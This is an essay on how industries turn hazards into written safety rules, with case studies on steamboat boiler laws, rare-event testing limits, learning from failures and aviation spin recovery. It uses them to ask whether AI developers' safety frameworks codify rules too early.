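# How industries turn new hazards into written safety rules, and whether AI developers are doing it too early

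## What makes a hazard fit for a written procedure

Codification means turning what practitioners or investigators have learned into written rules, standards or procedures. A hazard is a source of possible harm, as distinct from the probability that the harm occurs. In aviation, chemical processing and clinical anesthesia, people first handled hazards by skill and judgment, and later came to handle many of them with written steps. At first a hazard is novel: nobody yet knows its causes, warning signs or remedies, and people have to reason it out as it arises. It becomes proceduralizable when people understand it well enough, and it changes little enough, for written steps to control it reliably.

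The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now writing their own safety rules, called AI safety frameworks. These published policies describe how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. They typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer is supposed to apply stronger safeguards. The frameworks may be a workable early stage of the process that older industries went through, or they may be premature codification. Codification is premature when a rule is set before anyone understands the hazard well enough, so that the rule misdirects effort, gives false assurance or blocks learning. To judge which description fits, we need to know what makes a hazard ready for a rule.

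Some hazards are ready for a written rule almost at once. In 1842 a train crash at Meudon, in France, started a fire that killed 55 passengers, many of whom could not escape because railway staff had locked the carriage doors. The railway then changed its rule to leave the doors unlocked (Le Coze and Journé, *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety*, 2024). Steam boilers, by contrast, had been exploding on American steamboats for almost a century before the country's engineers published a national code for building them.

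### Skill, rule and reasoning

A written procedure suits one of three modes of human performance. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory who studied industrial plant operators, described the three modes in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983).

Skill-based performance is practiced routine, like riding a bicycle, which people do without conscious attention and usually can't explain. In rule-based performance, someone recognizes a familiar situation and applies a stored rule that they can state. The rule may come from experience, a colleague or a written instruction. In knowledge-based performance, someone faces an unfamiliar situation that no rule they know covers. They have to set an explicit goal, think up possible plans, and test them by trial and error or against a mental model of how the system works.

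Rasmussen used a flowmeter to show how one instrument can serve all three kinds of behavior. An operator holding the flow at a set point follows the needle continuously and corrects for drift. An operator working by rule reads the needle as a cue. When the valve is closed, one reading is normal and another means the meter needs recalibrating. If the odd reading persists after recalibration, the rule no longer helps, and the operator has to reason about the pipes and valves to work out what could be causing it, such as a leak.

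Procedures belong to the middle mode, and they depend on the cue. To show how badly this can go, Rasmussen cited testimony that operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant gave to Congress after the 1979 accident. One operator explained that he had taken a high gauge reading to mean too much water in the system because the emergency procedure led him to, and the procedure covered only the accidents that the designers had anticipated. The reactor was actually losing coolant. Another operator said the crew tried several procedures in search of the one that fitted, but "it has not been written, in fact."

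A procedure helps only when someone can recognize the situation its writers had in mind and the response they chose works. If operators misidentify the situation, a procedure can be worse than none, because it can lead them to misinterpret the gauges and stop looking for the real problem.

### How much a rule leaves open

Rules also differ in how much they specify in advance. *Safety regulation*, by Hale, Borys and Adams, uses a classification that goes back to a 1998 paper by Andrew Hale and Paul Swuste. A goal rule sets the result and leaves the method open. It can be vague, like "drive safely", or concrete, like a yearly limit of 200 tons on a factory's mercury emissions. A process rule specifies how to decide what to do. It might require a risk assessment before any new task, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated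 use. An action rule specifies the behavior itself, such as requiring everyone on a building site to wear an approved hard hat.

Action rules are easy to inspect, since an inspector can see whether a guard is on a machine without waiting for an injury. People can also follow them in an emergency, when there is no time to think. But Hale and colleagues argue that the more specific the rules are, the more of them an industry needs to cover the same ground, and the more exceptions it meets, including cases where obeying the rule is dangerous. Accidents lead to still more rules, because investigators tend to trace them to a gap in the existing ones and regulators fill the gap with another action rule. Goal and process rules run into fewer exceptions, but they give companies less certainty about what counts as compliance, and they work only if the people who must translate them into behavior have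 the time, motivation, competence and authority to do so.

The three types of rule require different amounts of knowledge. Writing a goal rule requires knowing which harm to avoid and, preferably, how to measure it. A process rule requires a method of analysis that competent people can carry out. An action rule requires knowing in advance what will work. A regulator who understands a hazard poorly can therefore write a sensible goal rule for it but a bad action rule, so anyone assessing a charge of premature codification should always ask which type of rule is at issue.

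### Degrees of knowledge

Roger Bohn, who studied manufacturing, gave the idea of "enough knowledge" some structure by ranking knowledge of a process on a scale of eight stages. His article *Measuring and Managing Technological Knowledge* (1994) starts from the claim that how much people know about a process determines how they should control it. A student's outline of the article, Coggle's *Measuring & Managing Technological Knowledge*, lists the stages as complete ignorance, awareness, measure, control of the mean, process capability, process characterization, know why, and complete knowledge. Most organizations seem to be well below the top stage. In *An assessment of knowledge growth stages in organizations*, Alstete (2007) asked employees of 50 companies to place their employers on the scale, and the answers fell between "measure" and "control of the mean."

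Bohn (2005), in *From Art to Science in Manufacturing*, later reworked the scale into six stages and separated how well people know a variable from how well they know its effect on another variable, which the earlier version had combined in a single scale.

| Stage | Knowledge of one variable | Knowledge of how one variable affects another |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody knows that it exists | Nobody suspects a link |
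| 1 | People know that it exists and can describe it roughly | People see that the two are related, without knowing which causes which |
| 2 | People can measure it repeatably | People know the direction of cause |
| 3 | People can shift its average level, though it still varies widely | People know the size of the effect |
| 4 | People can hold its variation to a fraction of the uncontrolled level | A scientific theory gives the form and size of the effect |
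| 5 | Complete knowledge, which people can approach but never reach | Complete knowledge, likewise out of reach |

The two columns depend on each other. For instance, to adjust a variable, people need to be able to adjust one of its causes and know how large that cause's effect is.

Bohn then plotted how much people know about each step of a process against how much they rely on procedure to carry it out. Steps near the diagonal are in balance. Where procedure runs ahead of knowledge, people can still write the steps down, but the steps "will not work well." This is premature codification. Critics of early rules tend to forget the opposite error, where knowledge runs ahead of procedure and people leave to individual judgment what they could do more cheaply and consistently by rule.

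Bohn argues that knowing a remedy works is not enough, because a person who knows only what to do cannot diagnose the process when it goes wrong. Research at a tire-cord plant, described in *Inside the Learning Curve* (Lapré, 2011), suggests that an explanation also needs a tested way of acting on it before it can become a procedure. Quality-improvement projects that produced both sped up the reduction of waste, while those that produced only an explanation slowed it down. Many of these explanation-only projects came from central research staff whose theories were not ready for a full-scale factory.

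Bohn's scale measures depth of knowledge, but a hazard can also be too varied for written rules. The sociologist Charles Perrow addressed variety in a 1967 article on comparing organizations. *Comparative Analysis of Organizations*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the article, summarizes its account of work as depending on whether problems are few or many and whether people can analyze them. Perrow called work routine when exceptions are few and analyzable, and action rules fit it well. When exceptions are many but analyzable, as in much engineering, no list of actions will cover them, but a standard method of analysis may. In craft work, exceptions are few but hard to analyze, so people rely on experience and feel. When exceptions are many and hard to analyze, people have little they can write down.

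### Four conditions

Nobody quoted so far lists the requirements for a proceduralizable hazard in one place, but their work yields four.

1. People can recognize the hazard in time to act. This is Rasmussen's cue, and it presupposes that they can measure or at least see the variable that matters.
2. They know a response that works. On Bohn's scale, they know the direction of cause and roughly the size of the effect.
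3. The hazard comes in few enough variants to list. This is Perrow's question about exceptions.
4. The hazard stays the same long enough for the rule to be useful. Rasmussen observed that a rule reflects how the environment behaved in the past, and Hale and colleagues add that regulators often react to change more slowly than companies do.

All four are matters of degree, and an industry can often do better on one of them by investing in, for example, a better gauge or a more uniform design. They cover the hazard and what is known about it, but not whether anyone has an incentive to follow the rule.

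Many safety researchers would object that the list overstates how well procedures work on their own. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) contrasts two views of rules. In the first, rules are fixed limits on what workers may do, and violations are bad behavior to suppress. In the second, rules are local and changeable, and competence is largely the ability to adapt them to circumstances. French researchers similarly distinguish "rule-based safety" from "managed safety," the frontline expertise used to handle the unexpected, and Le Coze and Journé consider both necessary. The objection is sound. Even when a hazard meets all four conditions, written steps can handle most situations but not all, and someone still has to recognize the exceptions.

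### Steam boilers before the law

In June 1816 a boiler on the steamboat *Washington* blew out near Marietta, Ohio, and scalded most of the crew. It was the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat. Over the next three decades, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, 185 steamboats blew up on western waters and another 45 elsewhere in the country.

Engineers had many theories about why boilers exploded. Some thought that water in a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. One reputable engineer held that overheated metal turned any added water into steam so fast that the boiler burst. Western steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. Crews had also noticed that explosions were associated with low water in the boiler, but they didn't know why (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi,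 *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, 1994).

Recognition was poor too. Engineers judged the water level by opening small taps, called gauge cocks, set at different heights on the boiler. In the 1830s investigators at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, found that these taps did not show the true level. The historian John Burke reports this finding in a passage quoted in the forum thread *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*. Another contributor to the thread explains that at high pressure only an experienced operator can tell escaping steam from water that is flashing into steam. In Bohn's terms, people in the 1820s knew that water level was a variable and suspected that it mattered, but they could not measure it reliably or say what effect it had, so the first two conditions were both missing.

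Two attempts to write rules in this state of ignorance went wrong. After the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbor in 1824, members of the House of Representatives discussed outlawing high-pressure boilers, but the proposal died. Langlois and colleagues report that explosions of low-pressure boilers had injured more people up to 1832 than explosions of high-pressure ones, so a ban might well have targeted the wrong variable (though these are raw counts, not adjusted for how many boilers of each kind were in use). French law, meanwhile, required every steamboat boiler to carry a piece of metal alloy that would melt at a set temperature and sound an alarm or open a vent. Nobody had tested this safeguard properly, and American experimenters later found that steam pressure could force some of the ingredients out of the alloy, which made the device less effective.

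But one early proposal turned out to be right. In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council failed to settle why boilers exploded but recommended rules anyway: two safety valves on each boiler, one of them locked against tampering, and a strength test like the one gunmakers used for barrels. The state legislature ignored the proposal, but Congress adopted very similar measures 35 years later. The panel's remedies did not depend on a theory of the cause, since a test above working pressure will find many weak boilers, whatever weakened them. This is a serious exception to the idea that understanding must come first, although in 1817 nobody could have shown that the panel's rules were better than a ban on high pressure.

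Experiments to test the theories of boiler explosions began after the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing perhaps 60 people. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute to investigate, the first time the federal government had funded private research. A committee under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache built a small glass-walled boiler to watch the water inside and a larger iron one to measure it. When the committee added water to an overheated boiler, the pressure fell, and adding more water made it fall further. In an abandoned quarry, the committee raised the pressure in boilers slowly, and they still exploded. It found no sign that water broke down into explosive gas. It showed that heating and cooling weakened metal that water did not cover, which finally explained why low water was dangerous. A separate group measured the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures.

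The Franklin Institute published its first report in 1836. Its investigators could now describe an effective response, and they recommended inspection, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. But they could not get that knowledge into use on the boats. Only 500 separate copies of the report were printed, and clear glass gauges that could withstand steam did not become practical until about 1850.

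### The laws of 1838 and 1852

In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Within months Congress passed the first federal safety law, which required boat owners to have their boilers inspected every six months but gave inspectors no criteria. Inspectors looked the boilers over, and Langlois and colleagues judge a visual check without a pressure test essentially useless. In terms of the four conditions, inspectors had no way to recognize a dangerous boiler, although the Institute had supplied much of the knowledge they needed. More knowledge would not have fixed the law's other faults. An inspector's only income was a five-dollar fee from the boat's owner, and, according to *Invention & Technology*, he had practically no power to stop a boat that failed.

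The act of 1852 replaced visual inspection of boilers with a yearly pressure test. Inspectors had to fill the boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Congress also required safety valves (one of them in a locked case), an adequate supply of feed water, and boiler plate stamped with its quality. It set up a federal inspection service that licensed engineers and pilots.

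By then the remaining conditions also held, at least on the western rivers. By the end of the 1830s, boatbuilders there had settled on one basic design, a simple high-pressure engine fed by a row of cylindrical wrought-iron boilers. So one test could work for nearly every boat, and it would still make sense some years later.

Langlois and colleagues measured the effect of the two laws with a regression on yearly explosions per million person-miles from 1825 to 1860, controlling for the passage of time, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. They found no detectable effect from the 1838 law. After 1852, the explosion rate was roughly 65 percent lower than the other factors would predict (the coefficient on the logarithm of the rate is −1.049, and e^−1.049 is about 0.35). The same calculation gives a drop of more than 80 percent for deaths.

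That is a large effect for a written rule, but it rests on only 36 yearly observations, and other things were improving at the same time. Before about 1850, the pumps that fed a steamboat's boilers usually ran off the main shaft and stopped whenever the boat did, which is why boilers exploded so often at or near the dock. Independent pumps spread quickly in the years just before the law. Congress also deserves less of the credit because the explosion rate had already fallen about fourteenfold, from 0.080 per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.006 in 1851, while boilermakers and crews improved their equipment and habits without an effective federal rule. Langlois and colleagues suspect that the government did more good by paying for research and spreading the results than by regulating.

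### Factory boilers and the engineers' code

The act of 1852 protected steamboat passengers. On land, factory owners kept installing boilers, which grew larger and more complex. Typical working pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Many users turned up the pressure to get more work out of their boilers. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s, the society's first decade. Engineers of that time understood boilers far better than Bache had, but the third and fourth conditions were not met, because there were too many kinds of boiler, run in too many ways, and the hazard kept changing.

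On March 10, 1905, an old backup boiler at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through three floors and the roof. The collapse and fire killed 58 people and injured 117. A manager at the Hartford Steam Boiler insurance company found no carelessness in how the staff had run the boiler and blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover" (quoted in J. F. Ahern, *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel*, 2015). For defects of that kind, even the first condition was still unmet half a century after Congress had apparently met it for steamboats.

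Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 despite manufacturers' complaints of needless interference, and a five-man board published detailed rules the next year, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company, proposed a national code. According to ASME, a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee that wrote it, and manufacturers, users and government agencies all took part. The first edition, dated 1914, came out in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages.

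The committee took a different approach from Congress. A construction code reduces the number of variants, because manufacturers who follow it build similar boilers, so the code helps create one of the conditions it needs. The society also took on the job of maintaining the code, which meant boilers could keep changing as long as the committee kept the code up to date. By ASME's count, the code now fills 28 books, 12 of them on components for nuclear power plants. That is about what Hale and colleagues would predict for rules this specific.

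The code even covers some defects that an inspector cannot see. Makers of older boilers overlapped the edges of the plates and riveted them together, and cracks can grow in such a lap seam over many years. John Bowditch, a curator at the Henry Ford Museum, advises owners of old boilers to have the seam x-rayed. The engineers who wrote the code relied on the boiler's age, a cruder cue that anybody can read from its papers, and barred lap-seam boilers more than 20 years old from high-pressure service.

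## How much experience it takes to support a rule

Steamboat engineers could learn from many boiler explosions on similar boats. Many other hazards cause harm far less often, or belong to technology that changes faster. The number of cases people see depends on how often a hazard causes harm and on exposure, which is the number of flights, operating hours, anesthetics or other uses in which it could have caused harm.

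### Counting rare events

Statisticians usually model rare events with the Poisson distribution. Suppose each use of a system has the same small probability of failure, p, and one failure doesn't change the chance of another. N uses will then produce pN failures on average. The probability of exactly k failures is e^(−pN) × (pN)^k / k!, so the probability of no failures is e^(−pN).

After N uses without a failure, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/N. This is called the rule of three. It holds because if the failure rate were 3/N, the chance of seeing no failures in N uses would be about e^(−3), or 5 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without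 a death can rule out only death rates above about 6 percent. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 uses without a failure.

The true rate may be far lower than the limit, so the limit is not a best guess. Combining several such limits to estimate the risk of a whole system makes the result even more pessimistic, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*.

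The bigger weakness is the assumption that p stays the same. If the manufacturer alters the system after 20,000 uses, the next 10,000 are uses of a different system. They count toward the 30,000 only if the change didn't affect the risk, and usually nobody knows whether it did.

### Learning time and the time between changes

A record with no failures limits how common a failure is likely to be, but writing a rule usually takes actual cases. A single failure may have dozens of possible explanations, and investigators narrow them down by finding what several failures have in common. If they need ten cases to see the pattern, and the failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, they need about 100,000 uses. That takes about five weeks at a million uses a year, but 20 years at 5,000 uses a year.

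| How often the failure occurs | Time to ten cases at 5,000 uses a year | At 100,000 uses a year | At 1 million uses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 uses | 2 years | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| Once in 10,000 uses | 20 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| Once in 1 million uses | 2,000 years | 100 years | 10 years |

These are averages. The standard deviation of the wait for ten cases is about a third of the mean, so the 20 years could easily turn out to be 14 or 26.

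People can base a rule on experience only if cases accumulate faster than the technology changes. This is rough arithmetic, not a result from the literature, and the figure of ten is just a round number. It also leaves out rules based on experiments, like the Franklin Institute's, or on remedies that work whatever the cause, like the Philadelphia panel's strength test. Having enough cases also does not guarantee that anyone learns from them. There were ten steamboat explosions in little more than a year, and engineers still argued about the cause for decades.

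An industry can learn faster by pooling cases. One hospital might give 5,000 anesthetics a year, so 200 such hospitals reporting to one place would reach a million. But pooling works only if the hospitals use similar equipment in similar ways, which is another reason to standardize designs.

Popular AI models provide a large volume of experience on which to base rules. They handle far more than a million conversations a day, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations could produce ten cases within hours, provided someone recognizes them. This volume helps less with harms that are much rarer or have never happened. Evidence can also become outdated quickly. Newer models have already surpassed some of those that researchers tested in trials of biological risk.

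### Experience curves

Accident rates tend to fall as an industry gains experience. The standard description of this pattern comes from manufacturing, where the logarithm of unit cost tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of cumulative output (Haunschild and Sullivan 2002, *Learning from Complexity*). In symbols, C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b), where C(n) is the cost of the nth unit and b is the steepness of the fall. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.32, cost falls by about 20 percent with every doubling.

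Accident rates fall as experience grows, much as costs do. American Airlines' rate fell from 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.8 in 1981–86.

An experience curve is only a correlation, though. Experience can only accumulate, so it rises along with anything else that improves over the years, including engines, training and government inspection. For example, the horizontal axis of Haunschild and Sullivan's chart of U.S. airline accidents is labeled "cumulative industry experience" but marked in calendar years. When they controlled for each airline's age, size and past accidents, the industry's total mileage had no detectable effect on accident and incident rates across all airlines. The fall in steamboat explosions before 1852 is hard to interpret for the same reason.

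*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), by the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, explains why the curve flattens. A program starts out with many faults, some of which cause failures often and others hardly ever. Those that cause frequent failures show up first, so programmers fix them first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total running time rose almost twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

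If hazards outside software behave similarly, the rules an industry learns from experience will cover frequent hazards first. A falling accident rate will then be good evidence about frequent hazards but poor evidence about rare ones.

A new design can also raise an industry's failure rate again. According to *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, new rockets have failed on their early flights much more often than risk assessments predicted, because the assessments typically describe a mature rocket, after tests and flights have exposed many of its problems.

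### What testing cannot establish

A developer could test a system before anyone relies on it, rather than wait for accidents. This works for moderate risks, but confirming that a risk is very small takes an impractical amount of testing.

The usual requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each plane has many critical systems that could fail.

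In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how much testing it would take to verify a similar target. Their example was a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years and produce only one failure, too few for a sound estimate. The rule of three doesn't make the test practical, since it requires 30 billion hours without a failure.

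Butler and Finelli looked at two ways around this problem. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. In one experimental program, removing six bugs cut the chance of failure per input from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent. If that trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

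The second is redundancy, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. To show that joint failures are rare enough in a particular system, testers would have to measure their rate directly, which brings back the original problem.

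Systems that act rarely are an exception if testers can run them much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that handles one input a day would need only about 16 months of testing if each test took a tenth of a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument. In their analysis, an observer who knows only that a system has run for t hours without failing should put the probability of it running another s hours without failing at t / (t + s). The odds are therefore even that it will run as long again, so the observer must see a billion trouble-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. If the system fails, the repair may introduce a new fault, so testers must rebuild much of their confidence.

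A developer's track record gives limited assurance about its next project. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, and nobody had any prior reason to trust it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the expected chance of failure is still 1 in 12. This estimate also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no good way to measure resemblance.

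Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that extremely reliable systems exist. They mention the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But they argue that nobody can know a system is that reliable until people have used it a great deal.

This affects the choice between types of rule. "No more than one failure in a billion hours" is a concrete goal rule, but a regulator cannot check it by testing. The guidance for certifying airliner software therefore set no numerical target for software errors and fell back on a process rule, recommending good development practices. Littlewood and Strigini objected that following good practice falls far short of showing that the software is safe enough. They looked more favorably on designs that require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines, for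 example, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs a lower failure rate has to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

### Near misses

Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are more common than accidents, so studying them makes the sample larger. Haunschild and Sullivan report that the nine largest U.S. airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year from 1986 to 1996. An investigator who studied both would have had almost seven times as many cases as one who studied only accidents.

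In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976 to pass on such lessons. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send it confidential reports of things that went wrong or nearly did. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA receives the reports and removes the names, because pilots are unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licenses. Jeffrey Cooper's study of critical incidents in anesthesia, also from the 1970s, used much the same idea.

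Near misses can mislead because people choose whether to report them, so the number of reports does not measure danger. Reported incidents rose substantially when the FAA introduced a computerized surveillance system in 1984, and Haunschild and Sullivan analyzed accidents separately from incidents, partly to check for this kind of bias. Near misses may also have different causes from disasters. They include only events in which something stopped the harm, so they may leave out the rare disaster that nothing would have stopped.

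Treating a near miss as a success is dangerous. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam came off during the launch of the space shuttle *Atlantis* and damaged a booster. The mission went well, and NASA did little to follow up. A few months later foam struck *Columbia*, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing the crew of seven. A major investigation recommended 29 changes only after the loss of *Columbia*, according to a release from the University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). A later study of NASA suggests that people notice more near misses when managers stress how much a project matters (Design World, *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies*, 2014).

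In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz examined how organizations learn from events that seldom or never happen. A near collision between two planes is evidence both that a collision could happen and that the existing precautions work, and people can't tell from the event alone which lesson to draw. They still thought that organizations could learn a good deal from a single case by studying it in detail, collecting the views of everyone involved, and looking at each decision along the way as well as the final result. Organizations can also imagine or simulate how the event might have gone differently. The risk is that everyone agrees on a convincing explanation that is wrong.

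### Whether organizations learn from failure

Haunschild and Sullivan tested this on 310 U.S. airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, and measured how varied each airline's causes were with an entropy index, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. The index is zero if all the causes fall in one category and rises as they spread more evenly across more categories. The researchers then estimated how an airline's accidents and incidents over three years affected its rate afterward.

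Airlines whose individual accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer of them afterward. An increase of one standard deviation in this variety was associated with about 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that varied causes force an airline to look beyond the pilot to deeper problems. One executive told them about two accidents, one involving ice on a plane and the other missing engine covers, that seemed unrelated until the airline realized that pressure to leave on time had contributed to both. The largest airlines showed no such benefit.

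Haunschild and Sullivan found that having more problems of one type led airlines to have fewer of that type later, but only for accidents and incidents with a single cause. Learning one cause at a time, by writing a rule against each, may therefore work for simple accidents but do little about those in which several things go wrong together.

Rocket launches seem to offer stronger evidence. Madsen and Desai, in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), concluded that organizations learn more from failed launches than from successful ones. They studied more than 4,600 launches, including more than 400 failures, in nine countries from 1957 to 2004. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they estimated that after a year organizations retained 89 percent of what they had learned from failures, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes.

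However, the method behind such results can show learning where there was none. Researchers typically use the numbers of past successes and failures in a regression to predict whether the next attempt will fail. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) tried this on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with the same 1 percent chance of failure, so no learning could have taken place. The regression still indicated that each past failure cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, which is more than the entire 1 percent risk.

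This happens mechanically because, when attempts are grouped by how many failures came before them, every group except perhaps the last is a run of successes that ends in a failure. Within a group, failure therefore always seems to become more likely as successes accumulate. To fit the data as a whole, the regression has to offset this with a negative effect for past failures. In the simulations, the usual significance test also gave a false positive closer to half the time than the intended 5 percent.

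Bennett and Snyder list both the airline study and the launch study among those that used similar regressions, but they did not rerun either. The launch study seems more likely to be affected by the flaw because it relied on these running totals. The airline study is probably less affected, because it used yearly rates and a three-year window, and its main finding concerns the variety of causes. When Bennett and Snyder studied liver transplants with a method that avoids the flaw, they found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failure. In some versions of the analysis, a failed transplant made another failure somewhat more likely.

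This fits better with what researchers have seen inside organizations. The committee that gave Bennett and Snyder's article a prize in 2026 considered such qualitative studies more informative on this question than regressions with the flaw (*Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*). Bennett and Snyder quote one of these researchers, Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of their organizations' failures were truly blameworthy and what share were treated that way. They usually answered 2 to 5 percent for the first and 70 to 90 percent for the second. People who expect blame don't report failures, so those failures are never counted among the ten cases.

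## How early aviation turned pilots' skill into procedures

An airplane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. If one wing stalls more deeply than the other, the airplane can spin, falling in a steep corkscrew. Many early aviators got into spins, but few survived, so other pilots had almost no first-hand accounts to learn from.

### Parke's dive

On August 25, 1912, Lieutenant Wilfred Parke of the Royal Navy was finishing a three-hour test flight over Salisbury Plain, in southern England, when his biplane went into a spin about 600 feet up. Within a week, *Flight* magazine published a detailed account, which Airscape's *In a spin* (2015) reprints. Parke first opened the throttle, hoping that the propeller would pull the nose up. He pulled back hard on the control that raises the nose and turned the rudder toward the inside of the spiral, the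 accepted remedy for a sideslip, in which an airplane slides toward its lower wing. None of this helped. About 50 feet above the ground, he pushed the rudder hard the other way, and the airplane leveled out at once.

Parke had applied a rule for one situation to another that resembled it, much as the Three Mile Island operators later did. He escaped because he noticed how violently the spiral was throwing him outward, concluded that the turn mattered more than the dive, and tried to stop it.

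After landing, Parke went over the flight with the magazine's editor and two other leading pilots, and they worked out a basic remedy, according to HistoryNet. Other pilots could copy Parke because he told them exactly what he had done, including what had failed. The American stunt pilot Lincoln Beachey may have recovered from a spin earlier, but newspaper reports of his flights aren't detailed enough to confirm it.

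Even so, the remedy spread slowly. In 1914 Harry Hawker, a well-known test pilot, got into a spin and turned the rudder the wrong way, apparently unaware of Parke's experience. He survived only because trees cushioned the crash. Two years later Frank Courtney, a test pilot at the Royal Aircraft Factory in Farnborough, spun by accident, remembered Parke and reversed the rudder, then spun twice more for fun. The factory's chief test pilot, Frank Goodden, followed up by deliberately and repeatedly spinning the F.E.8, a fighter that had killed many novices. He found that pilots also needed to center the stick and then push it forward, a step missing from Parke's recovery.

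The physicist Frederick Lindemann then measured what happened in a spin. In the summer of 1917, with only about 50 hours of flying experience, he made more than a dozen flights at Farnborough, spinning repeatedly over a pinhole camera that tracked the airplane's path. He memorized the instrument readings during each spin, including those from an accelerometer on his seat, and wrote them down after recovering. His report of March 1918 gave the first hard data on an airplane's path in a spin and the stresses on its frame. Smithsonian magazine's *The Spin Debate* dates the tests to 1916 and credits Lindemann with the recovery procedure as well as the theory. HistoryNet's fuller account gives Parke and Goodden more of the credit for the procedure.

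British and French schools were teaching spins by 1917, before Lindemann's report. Instructors needed a recovery method that pilots had deliberately tested many times and could teach in a few words. The German air service never formally taught spinning, but one of its aces, Paul Strähle, learned spin recovery from an English article he had read the day before. He recalled that soon "everyone was spinning merrily."

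Today many pilots learn the steps as PARE, an acronym coined by the flight instructor Rich Stowell:

1. Power: close the throttle.
2. Ailerons (the hinged surfaces that roll the airplane): set them to neutral.
3. Rudder: push it fully against the direction of the spin.
4. Elevator (the surface that raises or lowers the nose): move the stick forward to end the stall.

Like most action rules, this one has exceptions. Some airplanes need a different technique, and some cannot recover from certain spins at all. *Army Air Corps Experiments on Tail Spins* (Sutton, 1930) reports that Lieutenant E. H. Barksdale died in 1926 while trying to find out why one military airplane was so hard to get out of a spin. New designs can make an industry's existing knowledge unreliable, as happened decades later with the Comet and Boeing 737 MAX airliners.

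### From recovery to avoidance

Parke knew the remedy, but he died in a crash less than four months after his famous recovery. His engine began to fail soon after takeoff, and when he turned back toward the airfield, he stalled too low to recover.

Most spins that kill pilots begin close to the ground. AOPA Air Safety Institute's *Stall and Spin Accidents* cites NASA tests from the 1970s in which recovering from a deliberate spin typically took about 1,200 feet of altitude. Pilots circling to land are usually lower than that. An FAA official told Congress in 1980 that only 7 percent of stall and spin accidents began high enough for a skilled pilot to recover fully. A recovery procedure that works with enough altitude may therefore be useless in most of the accidents it is meant for.

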